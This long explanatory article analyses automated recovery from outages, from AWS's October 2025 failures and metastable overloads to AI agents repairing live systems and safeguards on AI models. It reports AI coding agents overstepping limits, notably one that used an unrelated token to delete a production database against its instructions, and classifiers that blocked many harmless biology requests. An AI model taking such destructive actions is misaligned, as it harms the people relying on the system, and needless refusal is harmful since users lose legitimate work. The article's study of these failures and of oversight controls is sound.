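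The recovery then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new servers. New servers could start, but some had to wait for a working connection.

### Health checks that removed healthy equipment

AWS's network load balancers have a separate system that tests their equipment and removes anything unhealthy from DNS. That morning, this system put new servers to work before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on healthy equipment. The system removed that equipment from DNS, then restored it when the next check succeeded.

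This switching back and forth added work to the checking system and slowed it down. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to a whole group of data centres. This left some applications with too little capacity, so their users saw more connection errors. Engineers ended these errors by switching failover off, 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem. AWS doesn't explain why this took so long.

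In nuclear plant terminology, these were spurious actuations with a common cause. Requiring several checkers to agree would have helped only if some of them had working network settings. Switching failover off was reasonable, but for the next four and a half hours, a person might have had to redirect traffic if a data centre had really failed.

Other automatic corrections relied on new servers that AWS could not supply. When health checks failed, automation terminated servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, leaving parts of the service short of capacity. Redshift, a data-analysis service, began replacing machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start. Some customers' systems were stuck partway through the change, the last of them until 4:05 AM the next day. A simple precaution would be to confirm that a replacement is ready before taking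 the old machine out of use.

### Overloads that sustain themselves

The lease backlog fits the definition of a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues set out the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A common cause is the retry, in which a program that has waited too long for an answer sends its request again. Retries work well when a single message goes missing, but during an overload they add work to a system that already has too much.

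A hypothetical server can handle 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and try up to three times. If more than 5,000 requests are queueing, each new one waits over five seconds, so the server spends all its time on requests that clients have already given up on. Every new request then turns into three attempts.

| Normal load per second | Attempts per second during the overload | Change in the queue per second |
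|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | −400 |
| 300 | 900 | −100 |
| 400 | 1,200 | +200 |
| 700 | 2,100 | +1,100 |

The server can recover on its own only if three times the normal load is less than 1,000 requests a second, so the normal load must be below about 333. At 700, the server answers every request the first time while the queue is short. If a brief fault lets the queue grow past 5,000, the same load keeps the server overloaded indefinitely. Engineers then have to empty the queue or hold the load below 333 until the queue is short again. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) gives metastability as one reason why turning a system off and on again so often works.

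Recovery work lowers the limit further. Suppose a failure also creates 100 recovery jobs a second, and the server's clients retry these in the same way. The condition becomes 3 × (load + 100) < 1,000, and the limit falls to 233. An engineer who left recovery traffic out of the model would wrongly conclude that a load of 300 was safe.

According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), a system always recovers once the original problem has gone if its normal load is below a certain limit. That limit is the system's capacity divided by the largest factor by which an overload can multiply the work, and it is lower still if the overload also reduces capacity.

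Few operators want to leave two-thirds of their equipment idle to stay below such a limit. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. They also attributed at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade to metastable failure. These figures are approximate because they identified the failures from public incident reports and sometimes had to guess when a report gave little detail.

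### Is overload the real problem?

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom, and that the underlying fault is a set of components that destabilise one another as each tries to stabilise itself. This can cause oscillation instead of overload, as at a gaming company where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. AWS's health checks, which repeatedly removed and restored the same equipment, look more like this than like a simple retry storm.

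Their view also suggests a less drastic remedy than reducing the load: serving new requests before retries. In the invented example, the server could then answer all 700 new requests on time and use its spare capacity for the old ones. No new retries would arrive, and the server would recover at any load below 1,000. This is a strong argument against treating the limit of 333 as fixed, although the remedy requires the server to distinguish retries from new requests.

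Experiments on AI services show that the choice of remedy can affect whether service recovers. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded a language-model engine for 107 seconds, then returned the load to 60% of its capacity. Without retries, service recovered within the next 12 minutes. When clients could make up to four attempts per request, which could raise the load to 2.4 times the engine's capacity, they received no answers to the requests they made in that period.

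Cancelling work when a client gave up still left clients with only 12–38% of the answers. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, though many requests made during the overload went unanswered. In the invented example, the same cap on retries would raise the limit from 333 to 909. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the original request worked best, and eventually delivered every answer.

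But on the one model where Zhang and Wang combined this method with immediate cancellation, service no longer recovered, because the engine had dropped the original work before the retry arrived. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem. Testing the two corrections separately would not have revealed the failure. The experiments used artificial requests on a single processor, so the percentages may not carry over to a large service.

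### Finding the limit before deployment

Systems are certain to recover at loads below the simple formula's limit, but they often recover at higher loads too. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second, with up to three retries per request. The formula's limit for this server is 2.5 requests a second. After a spike, the server recovered quickly at a load of 8, but at 9.5 it was still stuck 600 seconds later. It could probably recover above the limit because its queue held about 100 requests and 90 were enough to make answers late, so a short lull could bring some answers back within the time limit.

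*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses increasingly realistic tools to find the real limit. A mathematical model tracks how many requests are queued and how many are waiting to be retried, and shows in seconds which settings look dangerous. A simulation checks these settings in minutes. The next tool, an emulator, is a dummy service on real cloud equipment and takes hours. Engineers then test the most worrying settings on the actual service.

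In one example, a server could handle 10 requests a second, normally received 5, and had a time limit of 5 seconds. After a ten-minute surge, it recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests but stayed stuck when the queue had room for 150, which an engineer might choose to avoid turning requests away. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so answers come too late.

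The tools can give different results. In this example, retries after the surge made up a 20% higher share of requests in the emulator than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. The tools can also test only the interactions that somebody has put into the model, so a model of AWS's server managers would have been useful only if it included expired leases.

### Breaking things on purpose

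Fault injection means deliberately disabling part of a system to see how the rest responds. Engineers could have exposed the lease problem by cutting the server managers off from DynamoDB, restoring the connection under a normal load, and measuring how long the leases took to return. The interruption would have had to be long, because the leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. After a five-minute test, most would probably still have been valid and the recovery would have looked easy. AWS already ran large-scale tests and is now adding tests of this recovery process.

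Such tests can cause the failure they are meant to detect. Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test at Twitter that pushed a core service into a metastable failure. The service's success rate stopped falling only after engineers had reduced the load enough. It is therefore safer to start with an emulator or an isolated part of the service, and to have a way to reduce the load ready before the test begins.

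### Limits and off switches

AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. Such a limit reduces the blast radius, the share of a system that an action can disturb, whether software or a person makes the mistake. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how an employee mistyped a command in 2017 and removed more servers than intended.

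A designer can work out a suitable limit on removals from the load. Suppose a service has 300 servers in three equal groups and needs 220 at its busiest. If automation removes a whole group, the remaining 200 are overloaded, and retries may keep them overloaded. A limit of 80 removals leaves enough capacity if the health checks are wrong. If a whole group really has failed, the limit leaves 20 dead servers in use, and about 9% of requests go to them. That does harm, but usually less than a collapse would. The automation should also alert a person when it reaches the limit.

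An off switch needs its own tests, because it has to work when the services around it are failing and engineers need to know what state it leaves behind. At AWS, switching failover off returned the healthy equipment to service, whereas a switch that froze the current state would have kept that equipment out. After the outage, AWS stopped the DNS software worldwide, which disabled a system that normally adds capacity and redirects traffic away from broken machines.

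### How Google uses STPA

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have used STPA since 2020. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* describes a major outage in 2021 involving a program that saved computing resources by reducing the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. Incorrect data made a critical service appear to need far less than it did, so the program scheduled a large cut. A delay of several weeks was supposed to give people time to object, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused the outage. Engineers had carefully checked how the program calculated quotas but had paid less attention to the data it received.

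*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes an analysis of the software that adds road closures to Google Maps. The software compared each new list of closures with the previous list, not with the map. If it failed to add a closure once, that closure appeared in both lists the next time. The software then found no difference and never tried again, so the map could stay wrong without any component breaking.

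Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, report that the road-closure analysis found seven critical flaws in 26 engineer-hours, after reviewers had already approved the design. They say the analysis prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region. They also say that STPA has several times identified flaws weeks before they caused a major outage. These cases show that the method can find real problems, but that finding a flaw does not ensure that anyone fixes it in time.

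Their training material applies STPA to a rollback, which returns software to an earlier version. A rollback is unsafe if the earlier version has a security hole or cannot read the current database. It can also fail if someone has since shut down a service that the earlier version needs. Klein and colleagues add a scenario in which someone presses a global stop button and cancels a rollback that the service needs, so a stop button can have side effects too.

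These results are encouraging, but they come from people who teach or promote STPA, as does much of the earlier evidence for the method. Google reports finding "hundreds of scenarios" across its systems but doesn't say how many would have caused an outage.

An analyst applying STPA to AWS's DNS software would have asked when it is unsafe to apply a plan and when it is unsafe to delete one. The natural answers are that applying a plan is unsafe when a newer one is in use, and deleting a plan is unsafe when that plan is in use. Together these describe the fault. But STPA could not have shown how many expired leases the server managers could handle, which requires a load model or a test.

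The method is also hard to spread. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop came, and that most of those who came did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google is now replacing the workshop with short recordings and templates, so that engineers can start analysing their own software as they learn.

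## AI agents that repair live software

The recovery programs at AWS followed rules that engineers had written in advance. With an AI agent, an engineer gives a language model a goal, such as clearing an error, and tools for changing the system. The model then chooses the steps. An agent can therefore try to fix faults that no rule covers, but nobody has checked its repair beforehand.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

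In December 2025, engineers at AWS reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem without supervision. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers and settings that a service runs on. The Financial Times published this account, citing four sources, and PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* summarises it. The agent's action reportedly caused a 13-hour outage (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

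Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It did not say how long the interruption lasted or deny that the agent had deleted an environment.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to Gizmodo, the newspaper had reported that this incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

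Both explanations of the December disruption can be true. The permissions determined what the agent could do, and the agent chose one of the most drastic options. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer trying to fix one problem would probably have looked for a smaller change first. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems. This is sensible under either explanation, although it gives up some of the speed that makes an agent attractive.

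In March 2026, Amazon held a mandatory meeting about several outages. Internal documents seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed changes made with the help of generative AI as one of several factors (Fortune, 2026).

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking software for car-hire firms. On 24 April 2026, one of its AI coding agents (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but that volume held the live customer database.

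The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had searched for a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings.

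When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In STPA terms, this is a wrong process model. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the agent writes it afterwards and it may only be a plausible story, but this one fits the facts. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits.

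Railway largely accepted this, but its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups had disappeared with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so the lasting harm was much smaller than it first seemed.

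A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command through a programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to backups. Like the automatic bleed that the CSB recommended after the Millard release, the delay protects against a mistaken command no matter who or what gives it. With the delay, the database would still have gone offline, causing an outage, but somebody could have restored it within minutes.

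### Hurried patches in November 2026

In the third episode, AI helped to discover two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, and people made the repairs. On 21 October 2026, three US agencies told organisations to install the patches immediately or take the affected systems offline. Several large outages followed within one week in November.

| Outage | Date | Operator's explanation | Link to security patches |
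|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and office services | 12 November | A problem during a network upgrade | Microsoft said it was unrelated to AI |
| US air traffic | 13 November | Excess data from routers | None found |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | Asserted by officials |
| National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | 17 November | Routine maintenance | Stated by the director of national intelligence |

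The evidence is best for the NSA outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes the director, Jay Clayton, as saying that the PHP patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". The agency's own description, routine maintenance, is vaguer but compatible with this. After the network returned, staff kept arriving at staggered times for fear that it could not handle everyone signing on at once. This was a manual version of the limit on incoming work that AWS engineers had needed in October 2025.

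It is less clear whether a patch caused JPMorgan's outage. The bank called it an isolated incident caused by a bug, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced it to a software release earlier that day, which could have been a security patch or an ordinary update. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that badly applied patches caused both the NSA and bank outages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed a patch at JPMorgan in an interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). These officials had access to information that the public did not, but they may have relied on the same briefings, and none identified the patch.

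In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the internet outages reflect a general pattern. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports with the outage tracker Downdetector in seven days, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common.

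The surge in patches raises the risk of outages even if it caused only one or two of these. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that emergency patches often go in without full testing. If a bank applies 10 patches a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, patches will cause an outage about once every eight years. At 200 patches a month, they will cause one about every five months, and if shorter tests also triple the risk of each patch, about every seven weeks. AI causes this increase by creating more repairs to make, even if people write, test and install every patch as carefully as they can.

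Waiting is also risky, because attackers can study a published flaw. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been used in real attacks. Companies can't reliably predict which flaws these will be, so they can't rush only those patches and test the others properly. But they can usually wait longer to patch a flaw in an isolated internal system than one in a public website. They can also install each patch on a few machines first and restart them, which would have been a good test for the type of failure the NSA had.

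### When the first repair fails

Some engineers want agents to be the first to respond when software fails. Boris Tane, who has started a company for this purpose, argues that agents should investigate and fix what they can, and call a person only when the problem is new. In a reply to Tane in August 2026, Hochstein predicted that an agent will one day make a hard fault worse. He worries that it will keep trying repairs that don't work before any person gets involved. Those who then step in will have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has changed since. Hochstein can also imagine them fighting an agent that is still issuing commands.

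None of the three episodes is an example of this prediction. PocketOS, for instance, lost its database to a single command. But Abdelwahab also observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help.

Limiting how many times an agent can try to repair a fault is a simple protection, and a rough calculation shows that the limit can be low. Suppose that 95% of faults are ordinary, that the agent fixes these 80% of the time on each attempt, and that it cannot fix the other 5%. The chance that the agent cannot fix a fault is 21% after one failed attempt, 57% after two and 87% after three. With a limit of two attempts, only 4% of the ordinary faults would be passed to people. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of doing new damage, the chance of damage from a fault the agent cannot fix is 19% with two attempts and 65% with ten.

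The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault will often make the same mistake again, which is a reason to stop even sooner. The limit also has to cover all agents working on the fault together, or a second agent may keep making attempts after the first has stopped.

### Simulating a repair before running it

Engineers can also test a repair on a model of the service before it reaches the real one. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that does this automatically:

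1. It receives a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types: restarting a service, draining work from it, shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting incoming requests, and rolling back its configuration.
3. A simulator tries each repair on a simplified copy of the service, in which small stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of measurements.
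4. A formula scores each repair. Repairs that score high enough run automatically, and the others go to a person.

The simulator follows the effects of a repair for 60 simulated seconds, up to three links away from the target. It counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The blast radius is then

B = sum of w × p,

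where w is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated period for which it is degraded. If a restart degrades a busy service (w = 0.8) for half the period and a quiet one (w = 0.2) for all of it, B is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

Weighting by traffic makes sense for a social network, where most harm comes from failed requests. But it could miss a disaster like the one at PocketOS. A store of backups receives almost no requests, so its weight is close to zero and deleting it would barely change B.

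### A score that one kind of repair always passes

GuardedAct combines the blast radius with a reversibility score r, which represents how easily someone can undo that type of repair. The result is the rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the current incident. A repair runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6.

B never exceeds B_max, so the rollback confidence RC is never lower than r. A configuration rollback has r = 0.90, so its RC is always at least 0.90, and it runs automatically even if the simulator predicts that it will disable every service on the map. Raising the threshold to 0.9, the highest value that Cai and colleagues tried, would not change this.

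The other repairs have to stay below a certain fraction of the largest blast radius.

| Repair | Reversibility r | Lowest possible RC | Passes if B / B_max is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 (always passes) |
| Limiting requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Draining | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

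The formula compares each repair only with the others on the list, so a repair can also pass because the model has proposed a worse one. In this invented example, the simulated blast radius of each repair stays the same throughout.

| Repair | B | RC if only the restart is proposed | RC with draining added | RC with a rollback added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1 | 0.10 (to a person) | 0.64 (runs) | 0.82 (runs) |
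| Draining | 2.5 | | 0.20 (to a person) | 0.60 (runs) |
| Configuration rollback | 5 | | | 0.90 (runs) |

If the language model lists only the least disruptive repair, a person reviews it, but if the model also lists two that are more disruptive, all three can run without review. The model's suggestions therefore affect how strict the check on them is.

A fixed upper limit on B, whatever the value of r, would be an easy remedy for both problems. GuardedAct already labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the decision rule does not use the label. A limit would also help if a reversibility score is wrong. Cai and colleagues based the five scores on only 30 past recoveries, or six per type if evenly divided. A configuration rollback is usually easy to undo, but if it reopens a security hole, undoing it will not remove an attacker who got in meanwhile.

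### GuardedAct's 500 trials

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They introduced five faults, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and an invalid setting, and ran each 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a language model that acted freely, a fixed set of rules, and a model that had to choose from the same five types of repair but had no simulator.

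| | Free model | Fixed rules | Model with five repair types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the service recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time (seconds) | 59.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 61.4 |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Damage to healthy services fell by 20.4 percentage points, and limiting the model to five types of repair accounted for 11.4 of them. This limit takes the least work to implement of any part of the system, and it would have been enough to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, because none of the five types deletes data. The simulator, the scoring and the human reviewers together accounted for the other 9 points.

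The free model did worst on the memory leak, where its restarts caused problems in three other services and damaged 35% of the healthy services. GuardedAct kept the damage below 10% for every fault.

The automatic share of the recovery is harder to determine. If each trial involved one repair, at most 65% of trials could have recovered without a person, so people contributed to at least 22 percentage points of the 87% recovery rate. Cai and colleagues do not explain who reviewed these repairs or how long the reviews took. An average recovery time of about a minute would leave an engineer hardly any time to read an alert, so the delay in practice would probably be longer.

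Two of the results are also difficult to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 sent only 5% of repairs to people and raised recovery to 94%. Removing the check reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points from its usual level, to roughly 70%. Removing the check should be much like lowering the threshold a little further, and running the last 5% of repairs automatically should not lower recovery by over 20 points. The version without the check may have differed in some other way, such as how it handled failed repairs. Until somebody explains the gap, the comparison of whole systems is better evidence than the figures for separate parts.

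### Deciding whether to act at all

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a program that decides which proposed repairs are safe enough to run. It can carry out a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence, or choose to leave the system alone.

They express this as a constrained decision problem. Each decision earns a reward r of +1 if it resolves the incident, 0 if it resolves part of it or calls a person, and a penalty if the repair fails or makes things worse. It also has a cost c, which is 1 for such a "false repair" and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the policy that achieves

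the highest expected total of r, provided that the expected total of c is at most ε.

Both totals count later decisions slightly less than earlier ones. The researchers set the budget ε to 0.10, or roughly one false repair for every ten decisions.

For example, suppose that three kinds of incident are equally common, each incident needs one decision, and the best available repair is false 5%, 15% and 40% of the time, respectively. All other repairs work and earn 1, a false repair earns −1, and calling a person earns 0. Repairing everything earns an average of 0.60 per incident, but 20% of incidents get a false repair, which is twice the 10% budget. Calling a person for every incident of the third kind lowers that rate to 6.7%. The agent can repair a quarter of those incidents and stay within the budget, which brings the rate to exactly 10% and the average reward to 0.55.

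The program finds this balance by penalizing false repairs. During training, the penalty weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. In the example, the weight settles at 0.5. A repair of the third kind then has a reward of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, so its net value is zero, the same as calling a person.

A budget limits only the average, so Dai and colleagues also check each repair on three separate scores:

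- Blast radius is the share of services that the repair is likely to disturb within 60 seconds.
- Reversibility is the chance that someone could undo it in time.
- Uncertainty is how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

A repair that fails any one check cannot run, so unlike in GuardedAct, a good reversibility score can't offset a large blast radius. In the researchers' example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might both work 70% of the time, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

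In one test, the network connection to a payment service failed. The standard instructions called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The program rejected the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the limit of 0.55. It drained the connections instead, and the service recovered in 52 seconds. The margin was narrow. If the estimated chance of undoing the restart had been 45% instead of 41%, the restart would have passed that check.

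### Fewer false repairs, or fewer repairs?

Dai and colleagues introduced 11 types of fault into Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. They recorded 8,320 decisions by a simulated operator that often chose well but sometimes chose at random. They trained the program on 70% of these decisions and kept 15% for the final test.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions passed to people |
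|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full method with a fixed rule for calling people | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

False repairs fell by 39% compared with the standard instructions, to 11.2%, still over the budget of 10%. With a budget of 5%, the figure was 7.8%. In practice, the budget was a target that the program could miss, although Dai and colleagues call it a hard requirement.

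The researchers do not specify what the 11.2% is a percentage of, so it is unclear how impressive the fall is. The training budget counts false repairs as a share of all decisions, including those passed to people. If the results do the same, the false repairs came from the 63.5% of decisions that the program kept, and at least 17.6% of the repairs it carried out were false. The rate with the standard instructions was only slightly higher, at 18.3%. An operator who used those instructions and passed a random 36.5% of decisions to people would have had a false repair rate of 11.6%. On this reading, nearly all of the improvement came from attempting fewer repairs. If the 11.2% covers only repairs that the program carried out, the improvement is substantial.

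The researchers could have settled this by including the standard instructions in their comparison at equal workloads, but they left them out. For that comparison, they adjusted several methods so that each passed about 34% of decisions to people. Their own method had the fewest false repairs, 11.4% against 13.8% for the next best.

The 78.6% success rate includes incidents that people fixed. If people resolved every incident they received, the program resolved about 66% of the ones it kept; otherwise, it resolved more.

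Under the rule for calling people, the program contacts the engineers on duty less often when they are busy. When their workload was at 80% of the maximum, the program passed only 2.8% of decisions to them, compared with 7.2% under a fixed rule. This saves their attention for the hardest cases. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when services are in unusual states and a wrong repair can spread furthest. A designer could avoid this danger and still save engineers' attention by having the program wait when a repair is risky and nobody is free.

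### Known faults and complete maps

Both experiments used demonstration systems with a few dozen components. The researchers introduced each fault themselves, and each had one known cause. The AWS outage of October 2025 involved several failures that triggered one another, so a program that looked for one cause would have found only part of the problem.

Both programs also need a map of how services depend on each other. GuardedAct's simulator treats the map as complete, and Dai and colleagues trained their blast-radius estimate on a fixed map. The agent at PocketOS apparently acted as if staging and production were separate. A simulator using a map with the same error would have predicted that the deletion was harmless. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the map from recorded traffic, although that misses connections that services use only in emergencies.

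A simulation can also fail because the diagnosis is wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GuardedAct may automatically run a repair that looks safe but targets the wrong service. To test this problem, Dai and colleagues replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of cases. False repairs rose from 11.2% to 15.1%, a fairly small increase. But a random cause will often conflict with the other evidence, which makes the error easier to detect. Real misdiagnoses are usually plausible, so they would probably do more harm.

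Finally, GuardedAct's simulations covered only 60 seconds, and Dai and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. Both experiments would therefore miss slow side effects like the gradual expiry of leases at AWS. Longer simulations would catch more of these effects but would delay the repair. A team could run a short simulation before acting and a longer one afterwards, while there is still time to undo the repair.

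## Automatic fixes for failures of AI models and agents

GuardedAct and similar programs repair the software around them, but sometimes the AI itself fails, for example when a model gives dangerous instructions or an agent copies a confidential file into a public folder. Engineers have five main ways to correct these failures.

| Correction | Who usually starts it today | What else it can disturb |
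|---|---|---|
| Blocking an output | Software | Harmless requests, and tasks that needed the output |
| Fallback to another model | Software, if a user or developer has allowed it | The quality of the work and the record of what the first model did |
| Stopping an agent in mid-task | Software or a person | Work left half finished |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A person | Prompts and tools that people have adapted to the newer version |
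| Retraining on the failure | A team, over days or weeks | Behaviour unrelated to the failure |

Software can carry out the first three within seconds. People usually decide on the last two, which affect everyone who uses the model.

### Blocking and fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers building their own products on Fable 5 had to set up this fallback themselves. If they didn't, they received a refusal when a request was flagged.

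At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all diversions. Some were certainly needless, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

A later update, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, while still generally catching harmful requests and those with both peaceful and dangerous uses. If the new classifier still caught nearly everything dangerous that the old one had caught, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were needless by Anthropic's later standard.

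Individual users' experiences can also differ greatly from the average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one outside tester saw fallbacks on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, and another saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist who paid for Fable 5 in June was mostly using Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted this because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Under the net-benefit formula from the Millstone case, averting a very large harm can justify many spurious actuations.

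Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic as saying that one safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective at some work on building competing AI models, without switching models or telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or the safeguard had been triggered. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback and called the earlier version "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

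Software that uses a fallback can fail to detect it, even when the fallback is visible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, so a monitor that counts errors will miss it. If the second model is overloaded, the fallback doesn't run and the developer's program gets the refusal. A sudden rise in refusals can therefore overload the second model and disable the fallback when it is most needed.

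### What the second model inherits

A model that takes over in the middle of a task has to continue work it did not start. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AWS, measured the effect on 500 real programming problems. The study paired a strong and a weak model from each of two families and switched between them at different points, in a total of 58,000 runs. The second model always received the files as the first had left them. In some runs it also received the full history of what the first model had written and done.

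| Switch | Weak model alone | Switch, with history | Switch, files only | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, strong to weak | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6, strong to weak | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Claude, weak to strong | 60.7% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6, weak to strong | 58.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |

Each figure is the share of problems solved. The scores for each model alone vary because the comparison includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

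A weak model does better when it receives the strong model's history, as happens in a fallback like Fable 5's. But the weak model's history makes a strong model do worse, so a temporary fallback can keep doing harm after the original model returns. For the Claude pair, throwing away the weak model's work and starting again was even cheaper and more successful than handing over everything.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found a possible reason by switching models between the stages of long shopping, travel and search tasks. In the shopping tasks, a large model normally mentioned checking its work more often than a small one did. After it took over the small model's history, it mentioned checking hardly more often than the small model. Replacing that history with a summary raised the large model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still lower than when it worked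 alone throughout. When the small model took over from the large one, using a summary instead of the full history cut the small model's score from 28.6 to 14.7.

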